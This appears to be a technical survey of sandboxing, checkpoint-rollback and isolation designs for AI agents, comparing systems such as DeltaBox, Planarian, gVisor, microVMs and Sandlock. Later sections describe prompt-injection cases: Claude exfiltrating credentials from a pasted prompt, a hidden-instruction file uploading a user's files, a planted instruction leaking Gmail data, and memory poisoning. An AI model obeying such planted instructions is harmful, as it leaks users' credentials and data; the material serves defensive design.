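DeltaBox checkpoints memory with the operating system's fork call, which copies a process. The copy is quick to make because the two processes share memory until one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the copy and keeps it as the checkpoint. To go back, it ends the current process and forks the frozen one. It also saves a CRIU dump in the background in case the frozen copy is no longer available.

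DeltaBox checkpoints the files and the process while the agent is between actions. After a restore, the agent can't run its next command until both are ready. Connections to the language model stay open in a separate process that DeltaBox doesn't roll back.

The table gives average times in milliseconds on the SWE-bench searches. Every system restored both files and processes.

| Method | Checkpoint | Restore |
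|---|---|---|
| Copy files, replay earlier actions | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker memory snapshot and disk snapshot | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU and file copy | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

E2B and CubeSandbox, another open-source sandbox system, give each branch of the search its own virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs all the branches inside one. This makes DeltaBox faster, but its branches share an operating-system kernel and any files outside the task's repository. DeltaBox doesn't checkpoint those files, so a temporary file left by one branch could affect another.

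CRIU with a file copy is a fairer comparison because it also works inside one machine. DeltaBox restored state more than 300 times as fast. The difference in checkpoint time matters less, since both methods can do much of the work while the agent waits for the model. CRIU with a file copy delayed the agent by an average of 91 milliseconds per checkpoint, and DeltaBox didn't delay it.

Dong and colleagues then replayed 12 complete searches. With DeltaBox, state management added 1% to 2% to the time taken by the model and its actions, compared with 64% to 86% with E2B and 74% to 104% with CubeSandbox. An agent that rarely returns to an earlier state would save much less time by using DeltaBox.

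The fastest restores use more memory because each checkpoint needs a frozen process. When DeltaBox kept these processes without limit, its memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. It can delete frozen processes and restore from the CRIU dumps instead, which takes 9.29 milliseconds. The fast method works only for a single thread, so DeltaBox also has to use the dumps when the agent has several threads or child processes running.

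### Planarian: including remote services

DeltaBox restores only what is inside the sandbox. Guo and colleagues designed Planarian to keep local files consistent with remote data. In their example, a corrected dataset is in a remote database and its report is a local file. Planarian's checkpoints, called statepoints, combine a file snapshot, a CRIU dump and a position in the log of remote requests. Each also includes a description of the state and notes on what happened when the agent previously continued from it.

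Most remote services can't restore an earlier state on request, so Planarian sends the agent's requests through a proxy that prepares a way to undo each one. Suppose an agent cancels an order in a database:

```
Request:        UPDATE orders SET status = 'void' WHERE id = 17
Saved first:    row 17, with status 'paid'
To undo:        put back the saved values of row 17
```

The proxy saves the old row and makes the update in one transaction, so the database never does one without the other. If the agent adds a row, the proxy saves its key so that it can delete the row later. During a rollback, the proxy applies the undo steps in reverse order. The order matters if the agent changed the same row twice, say from "paid" to "void" and then to "refunded". Undoing those changes in their original order would leave the row at "void" instead of "paid".

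This method assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If a colleague marked order 17 as shipped after the agent's update, a rollback could overwrite the colleague's change.

Forks are harder to support because two continuations that use one database can read and undo each other's changes. Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, can create separate branches. With other services, Planarian cuts off the forked sandbox's access through the proxy.

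After a rollback, Planarian keeps the agent's full transcript and adds a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts, so the model has information about what failed. The description is needed because the transcript still refers to files and database rows that no longer exist.

Guo and colleagues tested whether rollback helps agents by letting one use Planarian to return to earlier points in three games. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as high as an agent without Planarian in Mario, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and in a simplified version of Minecraft. Some of the improvement may have come from the snapshots, which can change the timing of the games. When Planarian saved the games but agents couldn't restore them, the agents scored higher than those without Planarian but lower than those that could roll back.

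The cost in other tasks was small. Guo and colleagues recorded agents' actions and replayed them with a snapshot after each tool call or database request:

| Tasks | Added time, Planarian | Added time, full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

Only the database test included remote state, and the prototype supports only SQL. The results therefore don't show how well this approach would work with calendars, email or payment systems.

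Planarian is faster mainly because it saves only changes. CRIU normally has to make a full dump the first time it saves a process after a restore. Planarian avoids this by resetting the record of changed memory before the process resumes. With 8 GB of data, it saved memory 74 times as fast as a full snapshot did, and files 231 times as fast. Rolling back 8 GB of memory was only 4 times as fast, because CRIU still had to rebuild the large process.

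### Effects that can't be undone

Restoring a checkpoint can't make someone forget a message they have read. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. Similarly, if an agent posts a password publicly, the owner can change it but can't undo anything people have already done with it.

Planarian rejects remote requests that it couldn't undo. This keeps its statepoints consistent, but it also rules out tasks whose purpose is to send something. Dong and colleagues mention delaying the output instead. An agent could write an email during the task and leave the harness to send it once the user or the search has selected a final version. Delaying output is especially useful with forks, because if eight forks each sent a customer their proposed reply, rolling back seven wouldn't remove the extra emails.

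A rollback can also make an agent repeat an action. Suppose the agent's own program runs inside the sandbox and sends an invoice after the last checkpoint. Restoring the checkpoint erases the program's record of sending it, and the agent may send it again. The harness can prevent this by keeping a log of outside actions where the rollback can't erase it, and checking the log before each new action. Repeating a download is usually harmless, so the log matters most for messages, payments and changes to other people's data.

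### Forks that draw the same random numbers

A checkpoint includes the position of any random-number generator in the saved memory, so all its forks continue from the same place:

```
Before the checkpoint:   import numpy as np
                         rng = np.random.default_rng()
In every fork:           rng.integers(0, 10_000, 5)    # the same five numbers
```

The code sets no seed, but this doesn't help. NumPy chose one at random before the checkpoint, and every fork inherited the result.

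This can make an agent far too confident in an estimate. Suppose it starts ten forks, and each estimates an average from a random sample of 100 records. If v is the variance of one estimate and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the average of m estimates is:

```
v × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m
```

Ten forks reduce the variance to v/10 if their samples are independent (ρ = 0), but if the samples are identical (ρ = 1), the variance stays at v, the same as with one fork. An agent that assumed identical samples were independent would report a standard error about 3.2 times too small. If it instead estimated the uncertainty from how much the forks disagreed, its estimate would be zero, because the samples are all the same.

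Identical random draws are sometimes useful. If two forks test different methods on the same random sample, a difference between samples can't explain why one does better. But the experimenter has to reuse the draws deliberately and can't count the forks as independent repeats.

Copied random number generators can also produce duplicate secrets. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper from AWS, examines this problem in cloud services that start programs quickly by copying a running virtual machine. Two copies could generate the same identifier, encryption key or nonce (a number that an encryption method must use only once with each key). If two customers' sandboxes generated the same access token, one customer could use it to reach the other's data.

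How much a fork duplicates depends on the type of checkpoint. Forks of a process on the same running machine share one operating-system kernel. Python's `secrets` module gets its random bytes from that kernel, so it gives each fork different values. A virtual-machine snapshot also copies the kernel's random number generator.

Virtual machines can correct this with VMGenID, a random identifier supplied from outside the machine. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the identifier changes when someone restores or copies a machine, but not after an ordinary pause or reboot. Since version 5.18, Linux has used the new identifier to reseed its random number generator. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* warns that programs may run briefly before the reseeding. Linux 6.8 added a notification that programs can wait for.

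Reseeding the operating-system kernel's generator doesn't change the NumPy generator in the example, which is in the program's own memory. Firecracker offers no general fix for such generators and recommends not using them before a snapshot. Reseeding also doesn't change values that already exist. If a program creates a key before a snapshot, two copies restored from that snapshot will have the same key, however well their generators work afterwards.

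AWS therefore tells developers to create identifiers, secrets and random values after each copy starts. Its Lambda MicroVMs service can run a developer's code at that point to replace anything that should be unique. Programs that use the encryption library OpenSSL also need a version of it that AWS has adapted for snapshots. AWS likewise advises against setting random seeds before the snapshot in SnapStart, an older feature that starts short functions from snapshots.

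The risk is greatest when one checkpoint starts many sandboxes. E2B can pause and later resume the same sandbox, or take a snapshot that can start any number of new ones. Besides random numbers, these copies can share network settings, and the FOSDEM talk *#snapsafety* gives the example of two machines with the same settings on one network. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) points out that copies may also have the same memory layout, which weakens a common defence against attacks that rely on knowing where data is stored.

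Reseeding each fork from the operating system makes the samples independent but prevents an exact replay unless the harness records the new seeds. For ordinary sampling, the harness can solve both problems by giving each fork a number and recording it:

```
fork_id = 3                                # different in each fork
rng = np.random.default_rng([7, fork_id])
```

Each fork now has its own stream, and anyone with the two numbers can reproduce it. Secrets should come from the operating system instead, because anyone who could read the record could recreate keys drawn from the stream. A replay should use new secrets, so its output will differ from the original wherever a key or token appears.

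## Isolation boundaries for untrusted code

Since no rollback can recover leaked data, it matters what code can reach in the first place. The main kinds of isolation boundary stop a request at different points, and one line of Python is enough to compare them:

```
open("/data/sales.csv").read()
```

To read a file from disk, the interpreter must make a system call, which is a request to the operating-system kernel. The kernel checks whether the user running the program may read the file and, if so, returns the contents. Without a boundary, an agent's code usually has the same permissions as the person who started it, so it can read that person's documents and private keys as easily as the sales data.

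In the table, the host is the machine that runs the sandbox. A flaw in anything listed in the third column could let code past the boundary.

| Boundary | What answers the file request | What must be free of flaws | What the code shares with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python | The functions left in the interpreter | The whole interpreter and its loaded libraries | Process memory, files, operating-system kernel |
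| Process sandbox | The host's operating-system kernel, after checking extra rules | That kernel and any supervising program | Operating-system kernel, permitted files |
| Container | The host's operating-system kernel, using the container's own view of the files | That kernel and the container software | Operating-system kernel, mounted folders |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel it uses | Operating-system kernel, but only indirectly |
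| MicroVM | The virtual machine's own operating-system kernel | The virtual machine software and the processor | Hardware, mounted folders |
| WebAssembly | A function that the host program supplies | The WebAssembly runtime and the supplied functions | Usually a process, and the operating-system kernel |

### Restrictions inside the interpreter

The earliest place to stop the request is inside Python, before any system call. Python looks up `open` among its built-in functions, so the line fails if the harness has removed it. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for agents based on small language models. Its persistent interpreter removes `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `__import__` and several other functions. EffGen also has a separate code executor that can use a container or a microVM.

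Removing functions costs no start-up time and prevents some accidents. But deleting a name in Python doesn't delete the object behind it:

```
prices = [100, 200, 300]
order = {"items": prices}
del prices
print(order["items"])        # [100, 200, 300]
```

The list survives because `order` still refers to it. The built-in functions also survive, because Python's own libraries still use them. Python objects hold many references like this, and programs can inspect them. If the harness runs in the same process, its objects, perhaps including its credentials, are in the same memory.

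The restriction therefore works only if no chain of references leads from something the code may use to something it may not. That is extremely hard to establish for a whole interpreter and its libraries. The operating-system kernel provides no second check, because the process still has all its usual permissions.

In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) describes spending three years on pysandbox, which hid dangerous functions and attributes from untrusted Python code. Testers found the first flaw three months after the release of version 1.0, and more followed. Stinner fixed them by blocking more of the language, until programs couldn't even delete a dictionary entry in the normal way. In 2013, participants in a security challenge still found two new flaws in less than a day.

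Stinner concluded that pysandbox was "broken by design" because a single bug anywhere in the core of Python, which had more than 126,000 lines of C code, could defeat it. The accumulated restrictions had also made it useless for anything much more complex than `1+(2*3)`. Stinner advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox, and repeated the warning three years later when another developer tried to restrict Python from within. Fijalkowski (2016), in *Challenge*, agreed and recalled telling Stinner at the start that the approach was "entirely unworkable".

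PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, has a sandbox that follows Stinner's advice to enforce restrictions outside the interpreter. The interpreter runs in a process that can't do any input or output of its own. When code tries to open a file, the interpreter sends the request through a pipe to an outer process, which can allow it, refuse it or return a substitute result. Even if the code tampers with the interpreter, the outer process still decides how to handle the request.

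Some agent systems from 2026 still restrict Python from within, but add other protections or limit their security claims. *ExecuGraph* (2026) removes dangerous functions and runs the code in a separate process, which doesn't inherit the access token in the harness's environment variables. The agent in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) can't use `while` loops or define classes, and it receives stand-ins for the harness's objects because the real ones might let its code reach the host process. *SPEAR* (2026) states that its checks are not "adversarial-grade". They are meant for a trusted model working on trusted data, and for sensitive data the paper recommends a machine without network access.

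### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox lets the code make system calls, but the operating-system kernel checks them against extra rules for that process. On Linux, Landlock can limit a process to certain folders and network ports, and seccomp can block whole types of system call. Apple's equivalent is Seatbelt. When the code requests `/data/sales.csv`, the kernel compares the path with the rules and returns either the file or an error. The code can't affect that decision by changing anything inside its interpreter.

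*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor, a separate program that makes decisions that fixed rules can't express. For example, the supervisor can hold an agent's file changes in a separate place until the user accepts or discards them. In that mode, it also handles the request for the sales file, so the code sees its own earlier changes. For network connections, the supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and connects to the copied address, so the code can't swap the address after the check.

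Wang and Zheng measured start-up time on a Linux workstation with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory, using the median of 20 runs of a command that prints a line of text. The command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, about 5 more than without it. In a Docker container, it took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 writes per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the unconfined speed.

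Some rules add more delay. If the supervisor has to approve each network message, a short exchange between two sandboxed programs takes 55 microseconds instead of 20. That hardly matters to an agent waiting seconds for a model, but it could slow a program that sends many small messages. Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran without changes once they had access to their temporary folders. Sandlock needs no administrator rights, but it requires Linux 6.12 or later. Its memory limits are also weaker than a container's against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's memory.

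### Containers and gVisor

In a container, `/data/sales.csv` exists only if it came with the image, the agent created it, or the developer mounted a folder that contains it. The host's kernel reads the file as it would for any other program. All containers on a server share that kernel, so a single vulnerability in it can compromise every customer on the machine (*Aquifer*, 2026). A process sandbox has the same weakness.

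Containers run most Linux software unchanged and need little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each agent's container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Running 512 of them took 5% of a 2 TB server's memory. With a DeepSeek model, executing code accounted for 2.3% of the total time.

gVisor, made by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. The system call from `open` goes to a program called Sentry, which does the work of an operating-system kernel but has no special privileges on the host. Sentry doesn't hold the host's files, so a helper called Gofer fetches the data, as *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) explains. The host's operating-system kernel still reads the disk, but it receives the request from gVisor and not from the untrusted code.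 An attacker would normally have to find a flaw in gVisor before even attempting one in the host.

The extra steps make system calls slower, and because Sentry doesn't implement all of them, some programs that work in Docker fail in gVisor. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare company's agent system, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads take 20% to 40% longer. Calls to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would barely notice the delay. The slowdown can be much greater for a busy server. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) sent 10,000 requests to a web server and recorded 220 milliseconds for gVisor and 15 for Docker. Both authors work for Edera, which makes a competing product.

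### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own operating-system kernel, which looks up the sales file and finds the disk blocks that contain it. The kernel requests those blocks by number from a program on the host, such as Firecracker, which reads them from a large file that serves as the microVM's virtual disk. The host therefore never needs to interpret the sales file's path. If the code takes over the microVM's kernel, it controls the microVM but still has to break through Firecracker or the processor's virtualization features to reach the host.

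Firecracker still relies on KVM, which is part of the host's Linux kernel, so Moore and Zenla count the whole host kernel among the things that must be secure. But code in a microVM can reach only a small part of that kernel. Virtual machines also share physical hardware, including processor caches, which can leak information. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) note in *Nanvix* that cloud providers can't safely let different customers use processor cores that share this kind of hardware.

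Starting a microVM takes longer than starting a process because the host has to create virtual processors, a virtual disk and a virtual network connection, and then start Linux. Once running, Firecracker created new processes faster than Docker in Moore and Zenla's tests, because the microVM's own kernel does this without involving the host. But it did calculations at about half Docker's speed, which they attributed to poor use of the processor cores they had assigned. Disk access can also be slow because Firecracker handles reads and writes one at a time (*The Computer System Trail*, 2026).

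Most Linux software runs in a microVM without changes, but the host must support hardware virtualization. Many rented cloud machines are virtual machines themselves and don't pass this support on. Moore and Zenla found that Amazon's cheapest physical servers, which do have it, cost over $4 an hour, while its smallest virtual machine cost less than one cent.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that can run inside another program, such as a web browser. To use it for an agent's Python code, a developer compiles the Python interpreter itself to WebAssembly. That interpreter gets its own block of memory and can't make system calls. To open the sales file, it has to call a function supplied by the host program, which can grant or refuse access. If the host program supplies no file functions, the code can't request the host's files.

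Like restricted Python, WebAssembly code often runs in the same process as the host program, but it receives no references to the host program's objects. The developer adds the functions it needs, instead of starting with all of Python and trying to remove the dangerous parts. The developer still has to trust the WebAssembly runtime and every function the host program supplies.

*WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) reports that WebAssembly starts much faster than containers but has fewer tools, less platform support and less predictable performance. Python fits particularly poorly because the agent's program runs in the Python interpreter, which itself runs in the WebAssembly runtime. *Bringing Managed Language Support to WebAssembly with External Library Linking* (2026) finds that the overhead of these layers adds up. The compiled parts of data-science packages also need WebAssembly versions.

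### When start-up time matters

Published start-up times vary widely because researchers measure different things. The table gives three sets of results, which are comparable only within a column.

| | Print one line (Wang and Zheng) | Start a container (Moore and Zenla) | Answer a first web request (Segarra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | About 1 ms | – | 3.3 ms |
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | – | – |
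| Docker | About 260 ms | 572 ms | – |
| gVisor | – | 684 ms | 161 ms |
| Firecracker, full start | – | 2,422 ms | 1,055 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | – | – | 69 ms |

Moore and Zenla averaged five runs on an eight-core server that already had the container image. Segarra and colleagues took the median of 1,000 runs on a 20-core server and included the time to set up the network. Their system, Nanvix, can start a virtual machine and respond in 7.3 milliseconds if another virtual machine for the same customer is already running. It does this by leaving most of Linux out of the new machine, so programs need to be recompiled. The prototype supports only one processor core.

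For data analysis, loading packages can take longer than creating the isolation boundary. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li et al., 2026) reports timings for a container that needed pandas, PyTorch and NLTK, a language-processing library. The container took 17.4 seconds to get ready when nothing was stored locally, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the libraries. Importing one of the three in a gVisor sandbox took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds when the files were already on disk. Restoring a snapshot with the package already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

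Readie prepares a small collection of such snapshots and picks the best one for each script. With 33 snapshots, it started 1,535 test scripts in a total of 0.33 hours, compared with 2.07 hours for one large image with everything installed. However, loading some packages changes how others behave, so a script could give a different result if its snapshot contains one of these packages, even if the script never imports it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving such packages out of the snapshots.

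Total start-up time also depends on how often the harness starts a sandbox. If an agent runs 40 short commands in a new sandbox each time, Docker's start-up adds more than 10 seconds at the speed Wang and Zheng measured, while Sandlock's adds about a quarter of a second. If all 40 commands run in one persistent session, the sandbox has to start only once, even if it is a microVM.

### Three designs at Anthropic

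Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a different boundary for each of three products.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets its own temporary filesystem, and the code has no access to the user's computer. This boundary mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another.

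Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's own machine and needs the user's files and tools. It originally asked permission before writing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they received. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and permission requests fell by 84%. Commands in the sandbox can write to the project folder but have no network access by default.

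Claude Cowork is for office work, and its users may not be able to judge whether a command is safe. It therefore runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user chooses. At first the agent's harness ran inside the virtual machine too, so the whole product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now help diagnose such failures.

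Stronger isolation can have drawbacks. gVisor on a remote server protects the user's computer very well, but a programming agent running on that server couldn't use the tools installed on the user's computer. The virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from a company's security software.

### Access that a boundary permits

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes a sandbox's boundary with its host from its boundary with the network. The host boundary protects the host's files and programs. The network boundary protects the data inside the sandbox, and also protects other people's systems from the agent. Hugging Face's sample container held an access token and had the network on, so it had only the host boundary's protection.

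#### Mounted folders

If a developer mounts `/data` with write permission, code in a microVM can delete `sales.csv` without breaking any rule. To limit this risk, Cowork offers three kinds of mount: read only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third still lets the agent overwrite a file with wrong data, so a user can protect the original by mounting it read only or keeping a copy elsewhere. The software also has to resolve any links in a path before checking whether the path is allowed, because a link inside the folder can point outside it.

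#### Credentials

Code can misuse any credential it can read. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists the defaults for Claude Code as of December 2026. The sandbox is off until the user or a settings file turns it on. Once it is on, commands can by default still read most of the machine, including the usual files for login keys and cloud passwords, and they inherit any secrets in environment variables, though users can change both settings. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools follow separate permission rules, and some add-on programs run with the user's full access.

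The network limits partly make up for this, since a command that has read a password can't send it anywhere until the user allows a destination. Without such limits, the model may be the only safeguard. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a harmful prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine instructions with a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user.

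A safer arrangement keeps credentials outside the sandbox and lets a trusted program use them on the agent's behalf. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a microVM that receives only a placeholder:

```
Request from the microVM:    Authorization: PLACEHOLDER
Request sent by the host:    Authorization: <real key>
```

A proxy on the host handles the microVM's network traffic and replaces the placeholder with the real key only in the agreed part of a request to the agreed server. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks attempts to send the placeholder anywhere else. It also removes the key from any reply. The agent can still misuse the service while the job runs, but it can't copy the key and use it later from another machine.

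*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that manage large groups of containers. Access tokens are kept outside the sandbox on separate tool servers, which accept requests only through a gateway that checks what the agent is asking for. The paper proposes this design but does not measure how well it stops attacks.

#### Permitted network destinations

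Egress control usually blocks all outbound traffic by default, then allows particular destinations. Podala Narasimha recommends rules based on domain names because a service's IP address can change. Sandboxes for generated code would normally have no outside access.

Tracekit Box gives the microVM no network card, so the code can only pass requests to a proxy on the host. The proxy looks up each address itself and refuses private addresses and those that cloud providers use to hand out credentials. If a destination isn't on the allowlist, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

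But approving a destination can allow more than the developer intended. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its egress rules allowed Anthropic's domains. An outside party showed Anthropic how an attacker could exploit this with a malicious file in a user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the domain was approved, so the attacker got the files even though the virtual machine had worked as designed.

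Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so anyone else's key no longer works. It now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function the domain offers, so a developer who allows a code-hosting site for package downloads may also be letting the agent publish files there. A rule that permits downloads from one project and rejects uploads is much narrower. Sandlock can apply such rules to particular web addresses and types of request, but for encrypted traffic the program inside the sandbox has to trust Sandlock's certificate.

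Ghosh acknowledges a similar limit in Tracekit Box, which controls which servers an agent can contact but doesn't evaluate what the agent sends to approved ones. Filters can also fail. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports such a failure in one widely used hosted sandbox.

In Anthropic's experience, gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software were all dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. This is one company's record, but it suggests that developers should review their own mounts, credentials and network rules at least as carefully as they choose an isolation boundary.

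### Light sandboxes or separate machines

Wang and Zheng argue that a process sandbox suits a programmer's own computer because agents there run many short commands, sometimes dozens a minute. A start-up time of 6 milliseconds makes it practical to confine each command separately, with only the access that it needs:

```
Command 1:   may read the customer file; no network
Command 2:   may use the network; can't read the customer file
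```

The first command can pass a summary to the second through a pipe. If a malicious web page misleads the second command, that command can leak the summary but not the whole file. A single virtual machine with access to both the file and the network would give every command inside it the same access, unless something inside the machine separated them. But a compromised first command could still put private details in the summary, and the protection depends on the developer dividing the task correctly.

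Ease of use also matters, because a sandbox protects only the people who use it. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited this small sample largely through personal and university contacts, so the true figure could be quite different.

The argument for separate machines is that they can protect the host from actively hostile code. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, on the assumption that an attacker already has full control inside it. Even if that attacker exploited a flaw in the microVM's kernel, they still wouldn't control the host. The same flaw in the host's kernel could defeat Sandlock, which treats that kernel as trusted. Wang and Zheng accept this limit and write that for hostile code from many customers "a microVM remains the right answer".

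Neither side has tested its system thoroughly against attackers. Sandlock passed ten checks that it allowed or refused particular actions as its rules required. Tracekit Box passed 13 checks, including one that the microVM had no network connection of its own. Its first version doesn't yet use the extra confinement that Firecracker offers for its own process on the host. Prasakis compared SideKernel with other products on 23 features related to ease of use, not on resistance to attack. The argument for microVMs rests mainly on their design, which exposes much less of the host to hostile code. Prasakis doesn't extend this argument to every case, and leaves open how a microVM compares with Seatbelt, since the answer depends on which threats matter.

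For a service that runs strangers' code next to other customers' data, the isolation advantage of a microVM's design should outweigh a second of start-up time. The choice is less clear on one person's computer, because the agent often needs the same files that an attacker would want. A virtual machine with all of those files mounted may protect them less well than a process sandbox with narrow rules. A developer can also combine the two by running one microVM for the whole session and sandboxing each command inside it. The microVM then starts only once, and a command that needs the network doesn't automatically get access to customer files.

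## How leftover state carries security risks

A sandbox limits what code can reach, but it usually isolates a whole session, not each step within it. Suppose an agent runs a script from an unfamiliar website and later calculates a company's payroll in the same interpreter. The sandbox may keep the script away from the host's files, but state the script leaves in the interpreter can still affect the payroll calculation.

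An attacker who controls the code c_i in the earlier formula can change the state s_(i+1) and so affect every later step that relies on it.

### From one step to the next

Python lets code replace a function in a module that is already loaded. If a malicious script replaces the function that rounds payments, payroll code that runs later in the same interpreter will call the replacement. The payroll code will look correct in the transcript, but its totals will be wrong. These errors can be harder to notice than those caused by accidental hidden state, because an attacker can make them small enough to pass as real results.

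Restarting the interpreter restores the function, but other changes last longer:

| Left by an earlier step | How it affects later work | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed function in memory | Later code calls it | A new interpreter |
| Changed package on disk | New interpreters import it | A new container |
| Changed settings file | Programs read it when they start | A new container, unless the file is in a mounted folder |
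| Background process | It can keep reading and changing files | Ending the process, or a new container |
| Password or access token | Later code can read and use it | Cancelling it, since copies may exist elsewhere |

Secrets left over from trusted work can leak to untrusted code that runs later. For example, an agent may load a database password to fetch some records, then install a package that nobody has reviewed. The package's code can read the password if it is still in a variable, an environment setting or a file. Deleting the variable may not help, because the open database connection can hold its own copy.

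Podala Narasimha cites a rule that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. In a persistent session, these can occur in different steps. An agent might run an untrusted script at step 2, load customer data at step 5 and get network access at step 8. If a function left by the script runs at step 8, it can send the data out. Giving each step only the permissions it needs therefore protects much less when the steps share an interpreter.

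### From one user or task to another

If a service reuses a sandbox, one person's code can access files that another person left there. ChatGPT had a similar problem with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users can build and publish. According to *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, all the GPTs a user opened shared one code container. Someone could upload a file of personal finances in an ordinary chat, then open a stranger's GPT that could read or overwrite the file.

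GPT builders were exposed too. When a GPT ran code, ChatGPT copied that GPT's private reference files into the shared container, where other GPTs could read them. The isolation between users held throughout, but it did not separate GPTs by different authors. The blog's author reported the problem to OpenAI in November 2023 and recommended a separate container for every GPT session. OpenAI addressed it in May 2024.

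Separate containers don't remove the risk if they share something both can change. Activepieces, an open-source platform for automating work with AI, stored different customers' code in a cache on the same machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-48499* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how one customer could read and change another's cached code. The changed code would run the next time the other customer's automated task ran. Version 0.84.0 fixed the flaw.

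A shared service can have the same effect. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported that ChatGPT containers belonging to different accounts could exchange data. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) explains that the containers all had access to an internal package service and code could leave messages in its records. In a demonstration, a planted instruction made a victim's session collect commands from those records and return data from the victim's Gmail account. The victim first had to paste a harmful prompt, or use a shared chat or custom GPT that contained one. OpenAI has since shut down that instance of the service.

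### From the sandbox to the host

Coding agents produce files that other programs will run. A project folder also contains settings that specify which commands editors and other development tools run, and some tools act on these settings automatically. If the agent can change these settings, it can influence a program outside the sandbox without escaping the sandbox itself.

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report seven weaknesses in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. The developers had fixed five before publication. Google gave the other two, both in Antigravity, a lower priority because it considered them difficult to exploit. The three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software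 to monitor this kind of activity, but the fixes support their claim that the weaknesses were real.

#### Settings loaded before consent

The harmful file can also come from someone else. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the folder's settings before asking. Those settings could include a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. A developer who downloaded a project just to review a colleague's changes could therefore run an attacker's command before saying whether they trusted the folder.

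Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, all involving Claude Code processing something from a folder before the user had agreed to trust it. The fix was to wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet.

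The fix asks for consent first, but users still have to judge whether a folder is safe, and most won't read every settings file. Their approval can also become outdated. If a user trusts a folder on Monday and an agent adds a new hook on Tuesday, the user has never reviewed that hook. A stricter tool could ask again after any change to a file that can start a command, but it would interrupt users more often.

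### From one session to the next

Many agents save notes for later sessions, such as a user's preferences or a summary of unfinished work. They may also load a file of standing instructions from the project folder. If an attacker's instruction gets into any of these, it returns every time the agent loads them, even if each session runs in a new container.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send future invoices to a different address for approval. The agent writes in its notes, "Invoices go to the new address for approval." A week later, a new session loads the note without the document, so the sentence looks like something the agent learned from its user.

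Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning. It warns that the risk is growing because more of what agents read now carries over between sessions, including saved memories, mounted folders and the files of agents that run on a schedule. It expects that this material will need better automatic checks when the agents start. Anthropic gives no figures for how often such poisoning happens.

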